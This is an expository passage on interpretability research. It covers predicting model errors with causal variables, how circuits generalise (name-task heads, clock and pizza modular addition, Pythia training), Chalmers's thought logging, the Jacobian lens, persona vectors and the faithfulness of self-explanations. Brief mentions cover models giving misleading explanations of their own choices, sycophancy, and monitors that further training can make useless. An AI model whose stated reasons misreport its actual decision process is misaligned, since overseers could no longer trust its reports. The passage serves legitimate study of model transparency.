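The researchers altered each task in two ways, which gave ten shifted settings. For example, they replaced American names with the names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese, and added a fifth option, "The correct answer is A", to the exam questions. The rule for finding the right answer stayed the same, but the model made more mistakes. On the name task, its accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with the Chinese names, and to 71% when the researchers turned the sentence into a story and asked which character probably received the object.

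Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a causal variable that researchers have already located. In the city task, the simple causal model is that Llama infers a country $V$ from the city and then outputs it. The researchers check a new answer in four steps.

1. On prompts that the model answers correctly, they use distributed alignment search to find the subspace of activations that carries $V$.
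2. They run the new prompt and save both the model's answer and its activations in that subspace.
3. They copy those activations into runs on several of the old prompts.
4. They measure how strongly each of these runs now favours the new prompt's answer.

Suppose the new prompt is about Osaka and the model answers "Japan". If inserting the value of $V$ from this run into runs on old prompts about Lyon and Quito also makes the model answer "Japan", it probably reached its original answer in the usual way. If the model mostly gives other answers to the old prompts, Huang and colleagues predict that its answer to the new prompt is wrong.

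Let $B$ be the background, meaning everything in the activations outside the subspace for $V$, and let $Y$ be the answer. The score estimates

$$P(Y \mid V) = \sum_B P(Y \mid V, B)\,P(B \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\left[P(Y \mid V, B)\right].$$

The last expression averages over backgrounds. It is a simple average over the old prompts because the researchers draw them without regard to $V$. If four old prompts give "Japan" probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.85, the score is 0.9. If they give 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.3, and the answer evidently depends on more than $V$. A forecast of Ana's coffee orders was safe only if her intention led to coffee whatever realised it. The researchers check a similar condition on each new run, but they vary what surrounds $V$ instead of what realises it.

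The score is low if $V$ has no clear value on the new prompt. It is also low if $V$ was correct but something else in the prompt overrode it, because the old prompts then produce a different answer from the one the model gave. But the score would still be high for a well-learned mistake. If the model has learned that Osaka is in China, the old prompts will produce "China" too.

### How well the check works

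Huang and colleagues report their results as AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is $5/6 \approx 0.83$.

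The obvious alternative is to use the model's confidence, the average log probability it assigned to the text tokens in its answer. The table compares the two methods in one shifted setting for each task, using the best of several versions of the confidence score.

| Task and change | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Names, written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Prices, with a different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.856 |
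| Cities, after examples from a single country | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, with a reworded request | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten shifted settings and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage is large in the top three rows, but in the last row it is smaller than the variation between repeated trials (0.056).

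Confidence became less reliable as the prompts became more unusual. In one version of the city task, the prompt gives two example cities with their country, then asks about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best versions of confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. Presumably the examples led the model to repeat "Suriname" with some confidence.

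Another comparison helps show that the causal variable matters, not just the elaborate procedure. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using activations. On the name task, a probe at the last position of the prompt scored 0.822 on ordinary prompts but 0.444 on the story version, which is worse than guessing. The same kind of probe scored 0.665 on the story version when applied to the subspace of the causal variable. Many activations therefore helped identify right answers on familiar prompts, but few still did so on the changed prompts.

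Huang and colleagues tuned each method on ordinary prompts, not the shifted ones. But they chose alterations that made the model noticeably less accurate, and they excluded responses without a clear answer, which were fewer than 10% of the total.

### What the score leaves out

On ordinary exam questions, counterfactual simulation, the causal method, scored 0.785 and did not improve on confidence, which scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except their format. Their causal variable for this task is the position of the chosen option, which Llama can represent correctly even when it chose that option because of a mistake in algebra.

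A variable can also strongly affect the answer but predict poorly whether the answer is right. Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions, but this relation did not hold when that accuracy was close to 1. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness badly on shifted prompts, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it later makes a mistake. For example, if Llama always recognises the word "Osaka", then recognising it is necessary for the answer "Japan" but does not help predict which answers will be wrong.

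Predicting that an answer is wrong is also less informative than predicting the answer itself. In the name task the two are nearly equivalent, because a wrong answer is almost always the other name. But the city data cover 158 countries, so a prediction of "wrong" leaves 157 possible answers. Moreover, the method needs the model's answer before it can assess it, which makes it closer to checking a decision someone has just made than to predicting what they will decide.

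The score of 0.997 on Chinese names needs careful interpretation for a similar reason. The causal variable is whether the right name came first or second, and the researchers allow its expected value to be read from the prompt. Anyone who can do that already knows the right name. The result is strong evidence that the position variable governs the answer on unfamiliar names, but it would not save anyone much checking.

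The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes warnings look more trustworthy than they would be in use. Suppose a check flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. On a balanced set, 90% of its warnings would be correct. But the model was right 96% of the time on the longer Harry Potter passages. Out of 1,000 such answers, the check would flag 36 of the 40 wrong ones and 96 of the 960 right ones, so only 27% of its warnings would be correct.

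Evidence from larger models is limited. On ordinary prompts in the city task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 with an older 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because every check requires an extra run for each old prompt, which would have taken too much computing power.

### When both names occur twice

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts for which its supposed rule gives no answer. The rule is to discard any repeated name and output the one that remains. They inserted "Mary was happy" just before the part where John gives a drink, so both names occur twice and the rule discards both. In a longer version, "Mary" occurs three times. If the heads suppress whichever name is repeated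 most, the model should then answer "John".

GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in both cases, though less strongly. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of the correct name over 200 prompts of each kind, and the odds that difference implies.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 (33 to 1) | 3.12 (23 to 1) |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 (8 to 1) | 2.72 (15 to 1) |
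| "Mary" three times | 1.23 (3 to 1) | 3.17 (24 to 1) |

The rule predicted the wrong answer. The isolated circuit predicted the right one, but its preference for that answer was much too strong. On the longest prompts, the circuit's preference was slightly stronger than on the original prompts, while the full model's had fallen by about two-thirds.

The circuit did well because the test removes the evidence that "Mary" is repeated and keeps the evidence about "John". To run the circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with average values. The circuit includes connections that carry the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, but none that carry a second "Mary", because the original prompts never had one. Nainani and colleagues traced the effect through particular heads and found that one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the two repeated names in the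 full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" when the circuit runs alone.

They then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, using path patching as Wang and colleagues had done. They found the same 26 heads, and no other head had a large enough effect to be added to the name movers. The only additions were connections from the extra occurrences of "Mary", which raised the total from 110 in the original circuit to 120 and 130 in the new ones. Run alone, the new circuits reproduced 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference.

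The list of heads carried over almost perfectly to new prompts, but the description of what they do did not. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair if a circuit is a set of parts. The old list would have been very useful for deciding where to intervene on the longer prompts, but nobody could have relied on the published rule to predict the model's output.

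The new circuits also don't fully explain how GPT-2 small chooses when both names are repeated. The model does better when the right name comes first in the prompt. The researchers found an early head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first and suspect that it helps determine the choice, but they left the details to later work. A better rule would have to include the order of the names, which the original rule leaves out.

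Huang and colleagues had more success with a similar task, partly because they measured the model's variable on each run instead of assuming that the model would compute it correctly on a new prompt. They used the general description to decide where to look for the variable, and based each prediction on the value they found.

### Clocks and pizzas

The problem is harder when researchers compare two networks, because the networks have no parts in common. The best-studied example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks placed the numbers on circles, but not all of them used the circles in the same way.

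One method, the clock, adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found this method in such networks.

The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre of the clock face that points to 15 degrees in one direction and 195 in the other. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 12 and 1 lie on the same line. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. Doubling either direction gives 30 degrees, the position of 1 on the clock face.

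Suppose the inputs are $a$ and $b$, and $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The two methods give each possible answer $c$ the scores

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for the neighbours 12 and 1, only 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for numbers exactly opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the clock face, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to tell apart.

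Networks compensate for this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the methods apart by removing circles. They compared a network with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, with a standard transformer. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it was always wrong for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, as the pizza formula predicts. The standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the output scores on each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

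Both networks got every sum right when intact. Knowing which method a network uses therefore doesn't help predict its ordinary answers, but it helps a great deal in predicting what the network will do when damaged. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same, so it takes a magnet to tell them apart.

Which method a network used depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, from none to all, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the amount rose. The switch came at a higher amount in wider networks. The clock method must multiply values, which attention can do, whereas the pizza method needs only absolute values, which the feed-forward part can easily compute. Some networks seemed to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

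Many networks used neither. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged their numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That description fits the standard networks that most of those studies train, but a forecaster who assumed a circle in every network that can do the task would often be wrong.

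### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Several numbers in that range have one of these remainders, but only 10 has both.

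In the networks, a neuron is instead active on each circle for a group of neighbouring answers that includes the right one. One circle can't single out the right answer, because the answers next to it score almost as high. If the 59 numbers are in their usual order, the number after the right answer scores $\cos(2\pi/59) \approx 0.99$, compared with 1 for the right answer. On a circle where each number is 17 places from the next, that number scores $\cos(2\pi \times 17/59) \approx -0.24$. Adding the scores from several circles leaves the right answer well ahead.

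McCracken and colleagues also prove how many circles are enough. Let $n$ be the number of possible answers and $m$ the number of circles, chosen at random. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every rival by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For a 90% probability and a lead of a tenth, five circles are enough with 59 numbers and nine with 5,900. The number of circles the researchers found in clocks, pizzas and simpler feed-forward networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. This scaling predicts how many circles to expect in networks that nobody has trained yet.

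The researchers tested the account on networks with one to four layers and many training settings. When they replaced first-layer neurons with simple waves fitted to them, the networks generally kept their accuracy. Later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. Even for this small task, the researchers do not know why adding a layer to one kind of network cut the number of circles from about $n/2$ to a handful.

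A shared algorithm at this level is compatible with everything that Zhong and colleagues measured. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that very different clock and pizza circuits can compute the same features. The abstract algorithm covers both circuits because it leaves out how a network combines $a$ and $b$. We need that detail to predict which sums will fail when only one circle is left. Similarly, Ana's intention covered all four of its realisers, but a forecaster could not tell from it which one would lead to tea.

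Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), and deny that the two circuits are different at all. They examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the clock and the pizza. They grouped all the neurons that used the same circle instead of studying neurons one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to the first feed-forward layer formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

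This is good evidence that the two networks are more alike in their early stages than previously thought. It doesn't independently support the shared algorithm, because all five people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one. Two networks can also form the same disc and then use it differently. Zhong and colleagues found that the difference between $a$ and $b$ affected the outputs a great deal in one network and little in the other. Any prediction about the effect of removing circles has to account for that result, whatever we call the circuits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a different shape, a torus, in networks that receive $a$ and $b$ side by side instead of added together, so a network's design still affects what it learns.

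### The same task during training and in larger models

Researchers can use language models to test whether an algorithm stays the same when the parts that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 versions of each model as it trained on 300 billion text tokens. They searched automatically for the circuits that models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters use for four simple tasks, including the Mary and John task. In another task, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

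Pythia models of different sizes acquired the relevant kinds of attention head at similar points in training. Induction heads appeared soon after about two billion text tokens, and name movers between two and eight billion, during or just before the models learned to choose the right name. Someone who had watched one model learn the task could therefore have predicted roughly when most of the others would. However, the two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, learned it more slowly than the mid-sized ones.

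Individual heads were less stable. Some did their job weakly or not at all later in training, but other heads took over, and the model performed the task as well as before, using the same overall algorithm. A circuit's membership usually settled once the model had learned the task, especially in larger models, but could still shift considerably late in training. Larger models also needed larger circuits.

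A Pythia model can keep the algorithm while its heads change, but Nainani and colleagues found nearly the reverse in GPT-2 small, which kept the same heads on prompts where the published algorithm failed. Anyone who says a circuit "generalises" should therefore specify whether the heads or the algorithm carried over. If engineers attach a monitor to one name mover, further training may make the monitor useless even though the model still finds the right name in the same way and forecasts of its answers still hold.

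The same kind of head can have opposite effects in two models. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct answer, "Mary". In the Pythia models, heads of this kind, which researchers now call copy-suppression heads, help by lowering the logit of "John". Tigges and colleagues explain that both names are already likely by the time these heads act, and that the heads suppress the one that occurs most often. A researcher who had seen only GPT-2 small might expect switching such heads off to improve a Pythia model's answers, but it would make them worse.

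Tigges and colleagues accepted a circuit if it achieved at least 80% of the model's performance, so their comparison could miss parts of the mechanism that differ between models. They also chose tasks that small models can learn. Their evidence that algorithms carry over to larger models is therefore weaker for abilities that improve substantially with size, which are the ones people want larger models for.

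Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further for a particular purpose, can also change a circuit. Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, but they cite *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* by Prakash and colleagues, which examined how models with seven billion parameters keep track of entities in a text. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens a mechanism, an old circuit description should still be useful afterwards. This is less safe to assume when developers fine-tune a model to behave differently, for example to refuse requests it used to answer.

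Joshi and colleagues recommend treating such cases as problems of transportability, a term from the study of causation for the conditions under which a result from one setting holds in another. Researchers would have to say what they expect to differ between the two models and why the difference should not affect the mechanism. They could then write down their predictions before testing the new model. For the name task, they might predict which answers will change, which kinds of head will still matter, and how far accuracy will fall if they switch those heads off. The copy-suppression heads are a reason to predict the direction of each effect as well.

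## Explaining a model's decision by what it represents at that moment

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers "8". A researcher could explain this by listing the parts of the network that produced the answer, or by saying that the model had worked out that the animal was a spider. The second explanation is like explaining Ana's order by her intention at 9:02, because it cites a belief-like state on one occasion. Other explanations of this kind cite a goal or a plan. Anyone who offers such an explanation has to say what it takes for a network to be in the state it cites, and how to check that the network was in that state.

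### Predicting a system from its beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an account of beliefs and desires that doesn't require looking inside the system. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what something will do. We can use its physical state and the laws of physics. We can assume it works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, then expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs are true. People who play against a chess computer usually do this, because they can't trace the electronics but can expect the computer to capture an undefended queen. Dennett thought that anything we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires.

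Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that this does not make beliefs merely a matter of interpretation. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full listing, even if the pattern has exceptions. Suppose that 1,000 digits alternate between 0 and 1, apart from ten errors. A full listing takes 1,000 bits. Listing the positions of the ten errors takes about 100 bits, and stating the rule takes a few more, so the alternation is a real pattern. Beliefs and desires could likewise be real patterns in behaviour, even if they predict it imperfectly.

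But we can't tell from behaviour alone whether Claude inferred "spider" or had simply learned to follow this phrase with "8". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places Dennett and Davidson in a tradition of interpreting people from their behaviour. Chalmers prefers an approach that David Lewis described in 1974, which starts from all the physical facts about a person. Nobody has those facts about Ana, but researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network.

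### A log of a model's attitudes

Chalmers wants researchers to use these facts to find a network's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain, and believing, wanting and supposing are different attitudes to it. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the attitude, since believing that an earthquake has happened is different from having an earthquake as a goal.

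He proposes a "thought logging" system that would list a network's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others, and which internal mechanisms were responsible.

The log could never be complete, because a system that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$, so it may have infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers suggests logging only the most significant attitudes, or only those active at the time. He locates active attitudes in a network's activations and inactive ones in its weights. An inactive attitude is like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

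A deeper difficulty is that philosophers have no complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Many theories explain content by what the state correlates with (information) or what it leads to (use). Existing methods tend to test one of these better than the other. The table lists some of the obstacles Chalmers describes.

| Method | What it can find | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which patches activations to locate a stored fact | Layers that matter when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" | It handles one fact at a time. After researchers edit the fact to "Rome", a prompt about a tower in Rome does not produce "The Eiffel Tower". |
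| Probes | Whether a network represents a chosen proposition as true | Each proposition needs its own probe, and researchers must know when the proposition is true. It is not clear how to extend probes to goals. |
| Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features out of millions | Concepts that are active, including ones nobody expected | They don't show how concepts combine into propositions, or which attitude is involved. |
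| Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out | Whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | The stated reasons may be false or leave out important steps. |

Researchers have begun to reduce some of these problems. Chalmers cites Feng and colleagues (2024), who combined probes for names and countries with a probe that detects which name goes with which country. This let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each pair.

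### Reading one run with a probe trained on many

Chalmers describes a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues of a network trained on the board game Othello. A probe can test whether such a network represents a black piece on square e4 at a given point in a game.

1. Researchers record the activations $h$ at one layer over many games, and note each time whether the piece on e4 is black or white.
2. They choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the formula below comes close to 1 when the piece is black and to 0 when it is white.
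3. They apply the formula to a single position in a new game.
4. They change the activations so that the probe reads "white", and see what move the network makes.

The formula is

$$\Pr(\text{black on e4}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2, the probe gives a probability of 0.88. Subtracting enough of $w$ from the activations to bring the sum down to −2 lowers the probability to 0.12.

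The last step matters because a probe can find information that the network never uses. When Li and colleagues changed the activations in this way, the network made moves better suited to a white piece on e4, so the state they had read also affected the move.

The reading is about one moment in one game, but the researchers could not have made it from that game alone. Nothing in the list of numbers $h$ is labelled "black on e4", and the weights come from other games. The claim that the network represented a black piece on e4 at move 20 therefore depends on its activations being of a type that occurred with a black piece there in other games. Even someone who prefers particular explanations to general ones needs this generalisation to identify the particular state.

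This doesn't mean the state's effect depends on the other games. A philosopher who thinks singular causation is basic can say that the probe only helps us recognise a cause that would be there anyway. But a reading is less trustworthy when the new run is unlike those used for training, as Huang and colleagues found with the story version of the name task.

### Words a model is disposed to say

A more recent method reads off words without training a probe for each. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation generally disposes a model to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they measured how a small change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would change the final layer at that position and later ones, written $t'$. They then averaged the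 results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

To read a single run, they multiply its activations by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into scores for words, as the network does after its last layer. The highest-scoring words are the reading. For the prompt about webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

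The researchers used an average to separate what a model could output in general from what it is about to output in one context. But the lens, like a task circuit, can misdescribe a single run, because it assigns an activation its average effect even in contexts where the activation has no effect.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested their readings by swapping one word's direction for another's. If the activations contain 3 units of the "spider" direction $v_s$ and 1 unit of the "ant" direction $v_a$, they exchange the two amounts:

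$$h' = h - 2v_s + 2v_a.$$

The swap leaves the rest of the activations at that point unchanged, and the network continues computing from there. After the swap, Claude's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

They repeated the test on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. After the swap, the model's top answer was the one that fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer, which addresses the concern that the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8".

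Another experiment tested whether these directions matter more than other activity that carries the same information. The researchers built probes for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each probe into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials on 90 prompts, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

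One of their examples is closer to Ana's choice. Each prompt gives a series of choices between A and B that ends in A, says the latest outcome made the model happy or sad, and asks it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one, though both prompts named both strategies. When the researchers swapped these readings between the two prompts, both choices reversed. The experiment supports explaining the choice by a plan-like state on that run, but it used only one pair of prompts and gives no success rate.

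### States that are present but make no difference

The lens can also show a state that has no effect on what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

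"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whichever task the model had, so the reading alone could not show whether changing it would change the output. Conversely, when the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own lines in the right place although no number appeared in the lens. It must have used some information about line length in a form that the lens did not show.

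Another experiment shows how a reading that looks like an attitude can lead to a bad prediction. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had rejected. Straight afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared in the lens much more strongly than when the reply began with the preferred option. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given, and in almost all the others it stopped, though an observer might have expected it to change its mind.

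Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict in advance whether an arbitrary task will depend on these directions. Their lens also reads only single text tokens, and they can't make sense of some of its readings. When it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the three are related, so it provides much less than the propositions and attitudes in Chalmers's log.

### Traits and descriptions in plain language

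Some explanations cite a trait, such as a tendency to flatter people. Chalmers warns that a feature that becomes active when a model flatters someone doesn't establish that the model has the goal of being sycophantic. The model might equally have a disposition to flatter without any concept of sycophancy, as a person can.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes how to find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. The researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations in the second condition from those in the first. In a new run, how far the activations lie along this direction just before the reply begins helps predict how strongly the reply will show the trait. Adding the direction to the activations makes the trait stronger. The forecasts are better at detecting prompts that openly encourage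 a trait than subtler differences between runs, so they do less to explain why a model flattered one user and not another.

Researchers are also trying to describe activations in full sentences. Gurnee and colleagues describe three such methods. One inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model itself describe the activation. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations. The third trains a system to describe an activation in words and then reconstruct the activation from the description alone.

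Such descriptions can express relations between concepts, which the lens can't, but they take more resources to produce and may contain claims with no basis in the activations. Even an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains the necessary information. The system might encode that information in its choice of words, and a human reader would then misunderstand the description. Swapping or removing the described state would be a better test.

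### Asking the model why

The easiest way to get an explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons is to ask the model for one. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question that differed in at most two features of the case. The predictors always saw the original answer, but saw the explanation only half the time.

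If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the researchers measure the benefit as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, an increase from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30%, because the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. On 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

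Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the related answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people, asking them to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With the model's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% on Mayne and colleagues' measure. This gain isn't directly comparable with Mayne and colleagues' result, because the models and questions were different. People's confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38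 on a five-point scale.

The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled people. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

An explanation can be useful without describing what happened on the run it is supposed to explain. If Ana says she ordered coffee on Tuesday because she likes it, that helps us predict Wednesday's order, even if something else decided Tuesday's. A model might also state a rule it usually follows but didn't follow that time. The comparison with other models' explanations doesn't rule this out, since a model could be the best source on its own general habits. To find out whether the stated reason influenced the decision on a particular run, researchers would have to locate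 the corresponding internal state and change it.

### Whether circuits make attitudes redundant

A network's weights and input determine the probabilities of its possible outputs, so anyone who could follow the whole computation could predict what the network will do without appealing to beliefs or goals. Chalmers concedes that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better than one in terms of attitudes.

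A description of a network's attitudes can also leave out details we need to predict its behaviour. Suppose two networks answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is in France or Ghana. One works out the answer from a stored fact, that Paris is in France, while the other has memorised the answer to the whole question. A log of their attitudes would list the same belief for both. If an engineer changes the stored fact to "Paris is in Spain", the first network will answer "no", but the second will still answer "yes". We can predict this difference from the circuits but not from the shared belief. Similarly, in the Spanish passages, we need to know which parts of the network use "Spanish" to predict whether it will affect the output.

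The best argument for explaining a decision by its content is that content groups cases that a description of circuits would keep apart. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he placed an order. They would still miss something if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and that the market would have reacted the same way.

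Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a related argument using a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under different descriptions, in different languages and in pictures. It responds most strongly only to that bridge, and strengthening it makes the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. The inputs share a subject, which a list of the circuits for each input would not show. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models may connect such inputs in ways radically unlike human understanding.

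Gurnee and colleagues tested how well a shared representation predicts a model's answers. They took prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and in each one replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China". If different circuits read the same representation, an observer can predict that the model will give the answers for China without knowing how any of those circuits work. The model did so in this example. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

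A random change would almost never produce the expected answer, so even 76 successes are good evidence that different computations use the same representation. But the prediction failed in 60% of trials, which makes it a poor forecast. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The pattern is real by Dennett's standard, though it has many exceptions.

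Both sides need descriptions of circuits and of content to predict new outputs. A list of attention heads predicts little until we add what the heads signal, which is a claim about content. And a claim about content needs evidence about the circuits that use that content. So the dispute is mainly about whether it helps to call a state a belief or a goal, rather than just saying that some variable has the value "spider".

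A state explains a decision better if it plays the part that goals and beliefs play in people. Chalmers thinks that wanting something probably means, in part, doing what one believes will bring it about. If a chess program's goal is to win, we can predict that it will look for another winning move when its queen can't reach f8. We couldn't predict that from a feature that merely triggers the queen move.

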